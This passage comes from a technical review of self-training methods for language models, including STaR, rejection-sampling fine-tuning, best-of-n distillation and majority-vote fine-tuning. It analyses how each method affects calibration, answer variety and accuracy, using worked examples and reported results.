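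The theory also leaves out repetition. Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-following models for 2,500 steps on batches of 32 sequences, which is about eight passes over the data if each sequence held one solution. Fitting each answer twice lowered entropy considerably in the trivia experiment, so repetition may have contributed to the changes in these models too. Repetition can't be necessary for a gain, because the models that reason before answering also improved after only 300 steps, or about one pass.

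Some models got worse at other tasks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of shell programming. The two 30-billion-parameter models changed by about two points or less on the tests outside contest programming.

Zhang and colleagues didn't measure calibration. Higher pass rates don't show whether the model's confidence in a program matches the program's chance of being correct, and pass@5 can rise while the model remains overconfident in its wrong programs. The training targets give some reason to expect miscalibration on individual tokens. If the original probabilities in the invented example were calibrated, a student that matched its targets would make two errors that no single temperature could correct. It would be slightly overconfident at the lock, where 0.97 becomes 1, and underconfident about the top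 token at the fork, where 0.50 becomes 0.45.

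## Reasoning traces kept only when the answer is correct

A model's unfiltered samples contain no information about which answers are right, but an answer key can supply it. When a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers, engineers can compare the final answer with the key and train only on the traces (the written reasoning and answer) whose answers match. This method doesn't require anyone to write or check the reasoning.

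### STaR and hinted retries

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, proposed an early version of this loop, the Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a set of questions with known answers and about ten worked examples that show the model how to reason in writing. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes a rationale (its step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for every training question. It uses greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.
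2. The filter keeps the rationales that end in the correct answer.
3. The model retries each failed question with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint, and the filter keeps the successful retries.
4. The researchers delete the hints and fine-tune the original model on everything that passed, as if the model had solved every question unaided.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round.

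Zelikman and colleagues start each fine-tuning run from the original model to avoid overfitting, and they stop when accuracy levels off. They tested the loop on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter language model. On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with only the worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. STaR reached 68.8% without hints and 72.5% with them. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, the model started at 3.1%, and STaR reached 10.1% without hints and 10.7% with them.

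A correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. Random guessing gets 20% of CommonsenseQA questions right, and simple heuristics, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% right. Zelikman and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 to collect more solutions without hints. This produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and the resulting models were worse than those trained only on solutions from greedy decoding.

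### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws many solutions to each question instead of one. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) first fine-tuned LLaMA models on the solutions supplied with GSM8K. They then had each model write 100 solutions to every training question at a temperature of 0.7, and discarded those with a wrong answer or an arithmetic error. Many of the rest were near-copies, so they kept one solution for each distinct list of equations. Finally, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on both the supplied solutions and the ones they had kept.

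| Model | Correct solutions per question, out of 100 | Distinct solutions per question | Test accuracy without → with self-generated solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3 | 5.25 | 35.9 → 41.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5 | 5.26 | 43.0 → 49.1 |
| LLaMA-33B | 88.7 | 2.78 | 54.6 → 54.5 |

The number of distinct solutions seems to have mattered more than the total, since keeping duplicates gave similar accuracy. The 33B model generated the most correct solutions but the least varied ones, and training on them did not improve it. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.0 gave 4.77 distinct solutions per question, still fewer than the smaller models generated at 0.7. Pooling solutions from several models gave about 13 per question and raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 49.3%.

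The 33B model was right in 89% of its attempts at the training questions but on only 55% of the test questions. It had already trained on the training questions, so its accuracy there is a poor measure of how often it is right elsewhere. The filter removes only 11% of the samples, so it does little to correct the model and leaves the data close to the unfiltered samples of the previous section.

### The target that the filter sets

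Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes solution y to question x, and let p be the total probability of all its correct solutions. If the researchers could collect unlimited samples and keep the correct ones, the training data for that question would follow the distribution

target(y) = π(y | x) · 1[y is correct] / p

The middle factor is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If the model succeeds a quarter of the time, every correct solution becomes four times as likely and every wrong one becomes impossible. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the target to the model under the target, measures the size of this change:

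Σ target · ln(target / π) = ln(1/p) = −ln p

The divergence is 0.11 nats for a question that the model solves 90% of the time and 4.6 nats for one that it solves 1% of the time, so the filter requires the largest changes on the hardest questions. But four attempts at a question with a 1% success rate produce a correct solution only 4% of the time, so the model is rarely trained on such questions.

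The success rate p is also the probability that the model's final answer is right, so −ln p is the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the answer key. This is the main reason to expect good calibration. If every question stays in the data with a verified solution and counts equally, the loop is close to ordinary supervised training. Overconfidence then raises the expected loss, because cross-entropy is a strictly proper score. When the model's most probable answer is wrong, training on a verified solution lowers its confidence in that answer.

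Verified answers are still hard targets, though, so training on them for a long time can make confidence too high, as it can in image classifiers. In practice, the loop also drops some questions and gives others extra weight, which can make even a calibrated model overconfident.

### Questions that disappear from the data

In an invented set of 100 word problems, Ben has "three times more" shells than Ann. The correct answer is three times Ann's number in 60 of the problems. In the other 40 it is four times her number, because "three times more" there means three times as many on top of what Ann has. The wording doesn't show which meaning applies. A model that multiplies by three in 60% of its samples and by four in 40% is perfectly calibrated on these questions.

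With one sample per question, the model solves 36 questions in the first group (60%) and 16 in the second (40%). Of the 52 solutions that pass the filter, 69% multiply by three. In general, if an answer has calibrated probability q, its share of the kept data is proportional to q², because the answer must be both sampled and correct, each with probability q. A model that fits this data will multiply by three with 69% confidence but be right only 60% of the time.

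Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5, so a temperature of 2 would undo the error exactly. With two possible answers, the overconfidence gap is largest, at about 15 points, when the model starts with about 75% confidence, and there is no gap when it starts at 50%. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 1 would raise the 69% to 73%.

The damage depends on what the loop keeps:

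| Solutions in the training data | Share that multiply by three |
|---|---|
| One for every question, from the answer key | 0.60 |
| One sample per question, if correct | 0.69 |
| Every correct sample, for any number of samples | 0.69 |
| One correct sample per solved question, 4 samples each | 0.63 |
| One correct sample per solved question, 16 samples each | 0.60 |
| One sample per question, if correct, plus a supplied solution to every question | 0.63 |
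| The greedy solution, if correct | 1.00 |
| The greedy solution, plus hinted retries that always succeed | 0.60 |

Drawing more samples doesn't help if researchers keep every correct solution, because questions with the favoured answer also contribute more solutions each. Keeping one solution per solved question removes this imbalance, and with 16 attempts the model solves nearly every question. Yuan and colleagues' method partly limits the imbalance because it restricts near-copies and keeps the supplied solution for every question, but questions with more distinct solutions still count for more.

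The two ways of keeping samples correspond to different training objectives. As Zelikman and colleagues point out, training on the correct samples approximates reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer. If the researchers keep every correct sample, the average update follows the gradient of p and raises expected accuracy. If they keep one per question and every question gets solved, it follows the gradient of ln p. Writing s for the probability of multiplying by three, the objectives for the shell problems are

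expected accuracy = 0.6 · s + 0.4 · (1 − s)

expected log score = 0.6 · ln s + 0.4 · ln(1 − s)

The log score is highest at s = 0.6, where the model is calibrated. Expected accuracy is highest at s = 1, because the model is right most often when it always multiplies by three. The rise from 0.60 to 0.69 is one step toward s = 1, and further rounds with the same filter would continue it.

Greedy decoding produces the same result in a single round. The model multiplies by three every time, and the filter keeps the 60 questions where that is right, so the data contains no example of the other reading. A model that fits this data gives its answer with full confidence and is wrong 40% of the time.

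Hinted retries can repair this. Given the correct answer, the model can write a rationale that multiplies by four, and each successful retry returns one of the 40 missing questions to the data. In the final STaR run on CommonsenseQA, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions without hints, and hints added another 8.5%, or about two-fifths of those it had missed. If hints recovered the same share of the 40 missing questions, 79% of the kept shell solutions would still multiply by three. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the training questions, and more than 70% of the questions never entered the data.

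The shell problems are an extreme case because the model can't tell them apart at all. If a model can recognize from the wording which questions it is likely to fail, dropping them needn't distort its answers to the rest. It may stay as overconfident as before on the dropped questions.

Some of those questions are likely to be ones on which the model is confidently wrong. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, studied repeated samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics. It almost always solved about 40% of the problems and almost always failed about 18%. Harder problems usually produced a wider range of wrong answers, but on some the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. Their training pipeline drew 16 samples per problem and excluded any problem without a correct one. When one wrong answer makes up a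 large share of the samples, excluding the problem removes a useful correction.

### Loss of variety among the solutions

The exact target multiplies the probability of each correct solution by the same factor, so a model whose correct solutions use algebra twice as often as trial and error would keep that ratio after training. If variety among correct solutions falls, the cause must be something the formula leaves out, such as limited samples, a low sampling temperature or repeated passes over the data.

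Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked this loss of variety during fine-tuning. They trained Gemma-2-2B, a small open model, for ten passes over 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a dataset of rephrased mathematics problems with solutions. At several points they drew 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem. The fractions of distinct final answers and distinct sequences of arithmetic steps both fell as training went on. Eventually the model assigned most of the probability for a problem to a single line of reasoning.

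Pass@1 kept rising during this training, while pass@k for larger k peaked early and then fell. For a problem with success rate ρ,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)^k

Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time, which gives an average pass@1 of 50% and a pass@4 of 94%. If more training takes one success rate to 100% and the other to 10%, pass@1 rises to 55% but pass@4 falls to 67%. The model is now badly overconfident on the second problem if its wrong samples all give the same answer, because that answer has a share of 0.9. If the wrong samples are scattered over many answers, no answer has a high share. The fall in distinct answers in Gemma-2-2B suggests that at least some of its errors became concentrated, but Dang and colleagues didn't measure calibration.

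They attribute the collapse to ordinary overfitting, in which long training pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1. For reinforcement learning, they prove a related result in a simplified setting with several equally good strategies and one bad one. Whichever good strategy happens to be reinforced first is then sampled more often and reinforced again, until the model uses only that one. A penalty for moving away from the starting model prevents this, but the final variety can't exceed the initial variety. The result is probably relevant to correctness-filtered self-training, which resembles reinforcement learning, although the proof doesn't cover fine-tuning on a fixed set of samples. Raising the temperature restored variety in Gemma-2-2B but lowered pass@1, while averaging the model's weights with those of an early checkpoint improved both.

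Gurung and colleagues tested solutions generated by the model being trained, unlike the MetaMath solutions, which didn't come from Gemma-2-2B. They used programming problems that their model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved at most twice in 64 attempts. With four independent attempts at each of the 1,833 training problems, it solved 42, so the filter dropped the other 98%. Training on the correct solutions left pass@64 unchanged at 5.2% on similarly hard problems from two other benchmarks. On held-out problems from the training benchmark, pass@1 rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, while pass@64 fell from 21.9% to 19.8%.

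Asking the model to list different approaches and then write a solution for each worked much better. With four attempts per problem, the two versions of this method raised pass@64 on the other benchmarks to 15.5% and 17.5%. Training only on the *incorrect* solutions still gave 12.8% and 14.8%. Gurung and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than correctness. Part of the difference may come from the amount of data, because a model that fails nearly every attempt produces far more incorrect solutions than correct ones. But independent sampling did little better with 64 attempts per problem, reaching 6.5%, or 7.9% at a temperature of 1.5.

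### Calibration before and after STaR

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) measured calibration directly in *EpiCaR*. They ran three rounds of STaR with six Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on the MATH set of competition problems. Their main confidence measure is a form of P(True), the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They also drew 30 solutions to each of 500 problems at a temperature of 0.7, which gives an answer share. The table compares each original model with its STaR version.

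| Model | P(True): ECE | P(True): AUROC | Accuracy of the most common answer (%) | Answer share: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 | 3.8 → 4.4 | 0.100 → 0.092 |
| Llama-3-3B | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 | 10.6 → 15.0 | 0.084 → 0.046 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 | 23.6 → 21.6 | 0.047 → 0.053 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 | 39.6 → 48.8 | 0.118 → 0.117 |
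| Qwen-3-4B | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 | 54.6 → 54.6 | 0.057 → 0.123 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 | 58.0 → 57.8 | 0.077 → 0.101 |

These figures are mixed, although Yeom and colleagues write that STaR consistently harms calibration. On P(True), ECE rose in three models and fell in three, and it changed by at most 0.023 in all but Qwen-3-4B. AUROC improved in four of the six. The Llama models' accuracy on the full MATH test also hardly changed, so the training may have been too light to have much effect on them.

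Qwen-3-4B is the clear case of STaR harming calibration. Its ECE rose from 0.093 to 0.273, and temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.154. Its AUROC also rose, which means its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than before, even though its stated probabilities were less accurate.

The same model became much better calibrated on GSM8K, where ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099. The original model was wrong 15% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.15 of the 0.364, and most of it must have been underconfidence. A general rise in confidence would explain both results, because it would improve calibration on GSM8K, where the STaR version was right 86% of the time, and worsen it on MATH, where it was right 43% of the time. Qwen-3-1.7B became worse calibrated on GSM8K, where its ECE rose from 0.445 to 0.541. Its error rate was about 22%, so it was largely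 underconfident and probably became more so.

One reason for the inconsistency may be that STaR never trains the model to answer "yes" or "no" about its own solutions, so any change in P(True) is a side effect. Yeom and colleagues point out that the filtered data also excludes failed reasoning, so the model doesn't learn how failed and successful reasoning differ.

Training should affect answer share more directly, because the training data is the same kind of text that determines it. Consistent with this, the ECE of answer share fell in the three models whose most common answer became more accurate, though barely in Qwen-3-1.7B, and rose in the three where that accuracy stayed level or fell.

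The two larger Qwen models look like cases of sharpening. The accuracy of a single sample rose from 36.6% to 41.8% in Qwen-3-4B and from 40.8% to 47.8% in Qwen-3-8B, while the accuracy of the most common answer hardly changed. The models apparently learned to give their most common answers more often, without improving those answers. The AUROC of the answer share rose slightly in both, which could also happen if the temperature were lowered. With six models and 500 problems, a difference of two or three points in accuracy could be chance, so the pattern across all six is suggestive at best. The rise in ECE for Qwen-3-4B is harder to dismiss, because it also appeared with 5 and 10 samples per problem.

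*CADENCE* (Jha and Kumar, 2026) reports that a similar loop improved calibration. Jha and Kumar used STaR-style rejection sampling as a baseline for their own method and measured confidence by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 48.7% to 61.9%, and its ECE fell from 0.164 to 0.121. If the ECE comes entirely from overconfidence, mean confidence rose from about 65% to 74%, less than accuracy did. The model would then have become both more confident and better calibrated, as FixMatch did on STL-10. However, the baseline's scores changed when Jha and Kumar switched teacher models, so the model may not have written the solutions entirely by itself.

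### Traces from a stronger model

Engineers often apply the same correctness filter to solutions from a stronger model. The filter then removes fewer questions, because the stronger model solves more of them. If that model can also tell which reading of "three times more" is meant in each question, its kept solutions have the correct 60/40 split, and a student that can't tell the readings apart learns the right level of uncertainty. But the student also learns to write confident solutions to problems it can't reliably solve, and it may write confidently about new problems too.

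The effects on variety depend on the traces. Gurung and colleagues repeated their independent sampling with a 235-billion-parameter teacher. With a higher limit on answer length, training on the teacher's correct solutions gave a pass@64 of 13.4% on the two other benchmarks, compared with 5.8% for the small model's own. Training on varied solutions from the small model still did better, at 20.1% and 22.8%. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on traces from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and found a milder loss of variety than in Gemma-2-2B. Pass@k for large k improved more slowly as training went on but didn't fall.

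Deng and colleagues joined a few rejected solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to a correct one, with short prompts to reconsider in between, and trained other models on the result. LLaMA3-8B reached 51.4% on MATH, compared with 48.5% after training on the correct solutions alone. Wrong attempts with different answers worked better than repeats of the most common mistake. They measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether training on failed attempts also made the models less confident in their own solutions.

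Neither Deng and colleagues nor Gurung and colleagues measured calibration, so their experiments don't show whether a stronger model's traces are better or worse for calibration than the student's own. To test this directly, researchers could train the same student separately on its own correct solutions and on a stronger model's solutions to the same questions, then compare its answer shares with its accuracy in each case.

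Some evidence suggests that calibration depends on the style of reasoning as well as its source. According to Yeom and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models express their confidence more accurately when they check their work and backtrack during a long chain of thought. Yeom and colleagues tried to produce this behaviour without training by putting examples of slow, self-checking reasoning in the prompt. On MATH, the ECE of P(True) fell in four of their six original models, including from 0.196 to 0.134 in Qwen-3-8B. It rose from 0.376 to 0.605 in Llama-3-3B and from 0.093 to 0.275 in Qwen-3-4B, and both models also became less accurate. Imitating careful reasoning doesn't improve calibration in every model, so fine-tuning on traces that contain it may not either.

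## Best-of-n distillation

A correctness filter needs an answer key, which many tasks, such as summarising an article, don't have. Best-of-n distillation instead uses a scorer, usually a reward model, which predicts how much people would like a response. The model writes n responses to each prompt, the scorer ranks them, and engineers train the model to produce the top-ranked response in one try.

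### The distribution of the winner

Suppose that no two different responses get the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that a single sample scores no higher than response y, and F(y−) the probability that it scores strictly lower. All n samples score no higher than y with probability F(y)^n. These cases include the ones where every sample scores strictly lower, so that y isn't among them, which have probability F(y−)^n. Response y wins in the rest:

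P(y wins) = F(y)^n − F(y−)^n

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give a proof. With four equally likely answers and n = 4, the formula gives:

| Answer | Calculation | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 − 0.75⁴ | 0.684 |
| Second | 0.75⁴ − 0.5⁴ | 0.254 |
| Third | 0.5⁴ − 0.25⁴ | 0.059 |
| Worst | 0.25⁴ | 0.004 |

Entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.80 nats.

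Best-of-n distillation uses only the order of the scores. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the method harder to exploit through flaws in the reward model. The drawback for calibration is that a response that wins by a tiny margin gets the same boost as a clear winner, so the training target doesn't reflect how certain the scorer's ranking is.

Beirami and colleagues also show how far the winner's distribution can move from the original model. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original is at most

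log n − (n − 1)/n

which is 0.64 nats at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. Earlier papers had treated this as the exact value. It is nearly exact when every response is so improbable that the n samples are unlikely to include a repeat, as with long texts. With short answers it can be far too high. In the four-answer example, the true divergence is 0.59 nats at n = 4 and 1.33 at n = 16, and it can never exceed 1.39.

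The bound holds for any scorer, so best-of-n requires smaller changes on hard questions than a correctness filter does. For a question that the model solves 1% of the time, the filter's target is 4.6 nats away from the model, while the best-of-16 target is at most 1.84 nats away. Confidence can still change a great deal within that limit. If the scorer ranks every response ending in a certain answer above all the others, that answer's share rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)^n. At n = 16, a share of 0.20 becomes 0.97.

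### Confidence from n, accuracy from the scorer

Suppose the four equally likely answers are the options in a multiple-choice test, and the model can't tell which is right. It gives each option 25% and is right 25% of the time, so it is calibrated. Best-of-4 raises the share of the top-ranked option to 68% on every question, even if the ranking is unrelated to which option is correct. If we measure confidence as the share of the model's most common answer, its confidence is now 68%, while the accuracy of that answer is the fraction of questions on which the scorer ranks the correct option first.

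| Scorer's top choice is correct | Overconfidence gap at n = 4 (confidence 68%) | Overconfidence gap at n = 16 (confidence 99%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always | −32 points | −1 point |
| 68% of the time | 0 | +31 points |
| 25% of the time (chance) | +43 points | +74 points |

For a given n, entropy is the same in every row. The choice of n determines the model's confidence and the scorer determines its accuracy. Nothing in the procedure makes them match, so a large n is suitable only when the scorer is nearly always right.

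The table assumes the trained model learns the scorer's ranking perfectly. If the ranking were random noise, the model couldn't predict it for new questions, and its confidence on them would stay near 25%. A scorer with a consistent bias, such as a preference for familiar names, is more dangerous because the model can learn the bias and apply it to new questions too.

### BOND and BoNBoN

The simplest way to approximate the best-of-n distribution is to fine-tune the model on the winning responses. This minimises the forward divergence, which is large when the model gives little probability to responses that often win. The backward divergence is large when the model often writes responses that rarely win. Both are zero if the model matches the target exactly. When the match is imperfect, minimising the forward divergence tends to spread probability too widely, while minimising the backward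 divergence tends to concentrate it on a few good responses.

BOND minimises a weighted average of the forward and backward divergences. For the backward divergence, it estimates each response's rank by comparing its score with those of other samples. Sessa and colleagues tested this on summarisation with n = 8. Weighting the divergences equally reduced both, while minimising only the forward divergence led to smaller gains in reward. They warn that minimising only the backward divergence can make entropy collapse.

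Experiments in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) fit that warning. The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model to imitate other Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. The forward divergence raised the student's entropy and the backward one lowered it, whichever teacher they used. They applied the divergences token by token and used ordinary models as teachers, so this is only indirect evidence about BOND. But it suggests that two methods with the same best-of-n target could produce models with different confidence.

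BOND also avoids drawing many samples at once by repeating distillation with a small n. This works because taking the best of two samples from a best-of-2 distribution is the same as taking the best of four from the original.

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, found that fine-tuning on the winners alone barely improved on the original model. Their method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n samples. Under the exact best-of-n distribution, the log odds of the best sample against the worst are higher than in the original model by an average of

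(n − 1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

This is about 18 nats at n = 8, and part of the training loss pushes the model towards that value.

Gui and colleagues also explain why best-of-n is an attractive target. For long, varied responses, the best of n scores higher than a fresh sample from the original model n/(n + 1) of the time, or 89% at n = 8. No other distribution with the same divergence from the original model could raise that rate by more than one percentage point. However, higher scores don't show that the responses are correct or that the model's confidence is accurate.

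### The model's own likelihood as the scorer

The scorer can also be the model itself. Huang and colleagues call any score computed from the model alone a self-reward. Their theory uses the simplest one, the log-probability the original model assigns to the whole response, so their fine-tuning method trains on the most likely of n samples.

This adds no information about the right answers, so it isn't obvious why it should help. Huang and colleagues suggest that models contain knowledge that is hard to extract by sampling. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response, but finding the most likely of all possible responses can be intractable.

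Greedy decoding doesn't reliably find the most likely response either. Suppose a model starts its response with "First" 60% of the time and then continues in one of ten equally likely ways, so each of these responses has a probability of 6%. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Since" and then continues the same way in 90% of cases, so that response has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding picks "First" and ends up with a 6% response. Four random samples include the 36% response 83% of the time, and the likelihood score then selects it.

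Huang and colleagues tested whether likelier responses are also better, using several models on mathematics, logic and science questions, with up to 50 samples per question. Correct responses tended to have higher likelihoods than wrong ones, and choosing the likeliest sample was always more accurate than sampling once at temperature 1. It beat greedy decoding only for some combinations of model and task.

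Accuracy sometimes fell as n grew, partly because weak models' likelihoods were a poor guide to correctness. Another reason was that short responses tend to have higher probabilities, so the score sometimes selected responses that left out useful reasoning. Dividing the log-probability by the response's length generally gave larger gains.

### Coverage and the choice of algorithm

Fine-tuning on the likeliest sample works only if that sample turns up. Huang and colleagues measure how hard it is to find with a coverage coefficient, the average over questions of

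1 / (probability of the likeliest response)

If the likeliest response has a probability of 1% on every question, the coefficient is 100, and 50 samples include that response only 39% of the time. A few difficult questions can dominate the average. If the probability is 50% on half the questions and 0.1% on the rest, the coefficient is 501.

They call a model sharpened if it gives the likeliest response a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a fraction ε of questions. To achieve this, the fine-tuning method needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to

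coverage coefficient / (δ · ε²)

It also needs more samples when the class of possible models is larger. They prove that, in the worst case, no method that draws the same number of samples for every question and uses their probabilities can do much better when δ is fixed. A variant that adapts the number of samples to each question avoids this limit, and the number it needs grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

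The paper's alternative is reinforcement learning with the log-probability as the reward and a β-weighted penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal solution raises each response's probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales, which is like lowering the temperature for whole responses instead of single tokens. The basic version also depends on coverage, and it requires a clear margin between the most likely response and the next. A version that actively explores new responses doesn't depend on the coverage coefficient and, for some simple models, needs exponentially fewer samples than fine-tuning.

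Huang and colleagues treat the margin requirement as a drawback of reinforcement learning because they want to find the most likely response. But sensitivity to the margin can help calibration. If the model gives two responses probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49, best-of-4 by likelihood raises the first to 0.94, while reinforcement learning with β = 1/3 raises it only to 0.54. If the near-tie reflected real uncertainty, reinforcement learning mostly preserves that information, which best-of-4 destroys.

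The theorems assume ideal optimisation and a class of models that contains the target distribution. The results for reinforcement learning also assume the margin and some limits on the probabilities. None of the theorems implies that the most likely response is correct, and none concerns calibration. If the most likely response is right 70% of the time, a model that meets the definition with very small δ and ε is almost 100% confident, and so overconfident by nearly 30 points. Making the most likely response easy to find doesn't require that much sharpening, since Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds it once its probability exceeds one half.

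They also tested the fine-tuning method with 50 samples per question. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy rose by 19% on MATH but only 1.8% on GSM8K, relative to the original model's greedy decoding. These figures are probably optimistic, because they chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising without training and reported the best checkpoint. They trained Phi-3.5-Mini for 30 passes over the data. In the trivia experiment, a second pass lowered entropy considerably, so repetition may have sharpened this model more than fitting its targets required.

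### Higher accuracy with worse calibration

Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, derive when this kind of sharpening improves accuracy. If α is the power to which the probabilities are raised, then for any one question

rate of change of accuracy with α = covariance of correctness and log-probability

Sharpening therefore helps on questions where correct responses are more likely than wrong ones, and hurts where they are less likely. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 MATH problems, approximate sampling at α = 4 raised accuracy from 50.8% to 71.4%. As a control, Tomihari and Sato sharpened a network with random weights. Its average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero.

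A gain in accuracy can hide a loss of calibration. Suppose a model chooses between two answers on each of 100 questions, and each answer has only one wording. The model gives its favourite answer 70% every time, and the favourite is right on 70 questions. A single sample is then right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). After distillation on the most likely of four samples, the model gives its favourite 99%, and a single sample is right 70% of the time. Accuracy seems to have risen by 12 points, but the favourite is still wrong on 30 questions, and the model, which was calibrated before, is now overconfident by 29 points. A model that starts out underconfident could become better calibrated instead.

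When answers have several wordings, the likelihood score can favour the less common answer. Suppose one answer has a 60% share split evenly over 20 wordings, and another has a 40% share split evenly over two. Each wording of the first answer has a probability of 3%, and each wording of the second has 20%, so best-of-n selects the second answer whenever it is sampled. Best-of-4 raises that answer's share to 87%, but if the original shares were calibrated, it is right only 40% of the time. Counting how many samples agree on an answer would avoid this error.

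Researchers have mostly evaluated best-of-n distillation by reward, win rate or accuracy, and no one seems to have directly measured its effect on calibration. The nearest evidence comes from Sumit and colleagues, who trained the model on only the more confident half of its answers in each round of the trivia experiment. The model ended up 4.6 points overconfident, compared with 0.3 points underconfident after the same number of steps on a random half. It also lost entropy faster. This fits the expected effect of selecting by likelihood, but it is a single run, and the random-half result varied by about two points between seeds. The experiment also selected among answers to different questions, whereas best-of-n selects among answers to the same question.

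Calibration may depend on the training loss as well as the selection. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), fine-tuning Qwen3-4B-Instruct on data that included its own correct solutions gave an ECE of 0.034, compared with 0.135 for reinforcement learning on the same tasks. Direct preference optimisation, which like BoNBoN learns from pairs of responses, gave results similar to reinforcement learning. The training data also included reference labels for some tasks and examples of the model judging its own answers, so a model fine-tuned only on responses selected by best-of-n might not be as well calibrated.

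## Training on the majority answer

Without an answer key or reward model, engineers can still filter a model's samples by how well they agree. The model answers each question many times, and the most common final answer becomes the label. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) used this kind of vote to choose answers without training the model further, and suggested that low agreement could indicate low confidence. Training the model on the majority answers is meant to make a single response as good as the vote.

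### One vote between two answers

Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and another 0.40. The favourite wins a vote of three samples if it comes up two or three times:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.432 + 0.216 = 0.648

With five samples, the favourite answer wins the vote with probability 0.683. Suppose there are many such questions, the favourite is right on 60% of them, and the model can't tell which. The model is calibrated at the start. If it trains on one vote winner per question and fits the data exactly, its new confidence in the favourite is 0.683, the favourite's chance of winning the vote.

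| Samples per vote | Confidence in the favourite | Accuracy of the favourite | Accuracy of a single sample | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60% | 52.0% | 0 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60% | 53.0% | 4.8 points |
| 5 | 68.3% | 60% | 53.7% | 8.3 points |
| 101 | 98.0% | 60% | 59.6% | 38.0 points |

As in best-of-n distillation by likelihood, single samples become more accurate because the model gives its majority answer more often. If s is the majority answer's share of samples, a single sample is right with probability 0.6s + 0.4(1 − s), or 0.4 + 0.2s. Raising confidence by ten points therefore makes a single sample only two points more accurate. The overconfidence gap grows by ten points, because the majority answer is still right only 60% of the time.

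The vote adds no information about which favourites are right. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves more generally that a reward based on the vote carries no more information about a response's correctness than the response itself does. The label also omits the margin, so a win by 17 votes to 15 produces the same label as a win by 32 to 0.

The same training can improve the calibration of a model that starts out underconfident, such as the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested on GSM8K.

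### Fine-tuning on the winning traces

Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, tested majority-vote fine-tuning on PaLM-540B, a Google language model with 540 billion parameters:

1. The model wrote 32 reasoning traces for each training question at a temperature of 0.7, with a few worked examples in its prompt.
2. The researchers kept every trace that ended in the most common answer, whether or not that answer was correct.
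3. They put each trace into four formats, with or without worked examples in the prompt, and with the full reasoning or only the answer as the target.
4. They fine-tuned the model on the result for 10,000 steps.

The table shows accuracy on four of the paper's six benchmarks. DROP tests numerical reasoning about a passage, OpenBookQA tests commonsense reasoning, and ANLI-A3 tests whether a model can tell how two sentences relate logically.

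| Benchmark | One trace, before → after (%) | Vote of 32, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5 → 73.5 | 74.4 → 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 → 76.2 | 78.2 → 83.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 → 93.0 | 90.0 → 94.4 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 67.9 |

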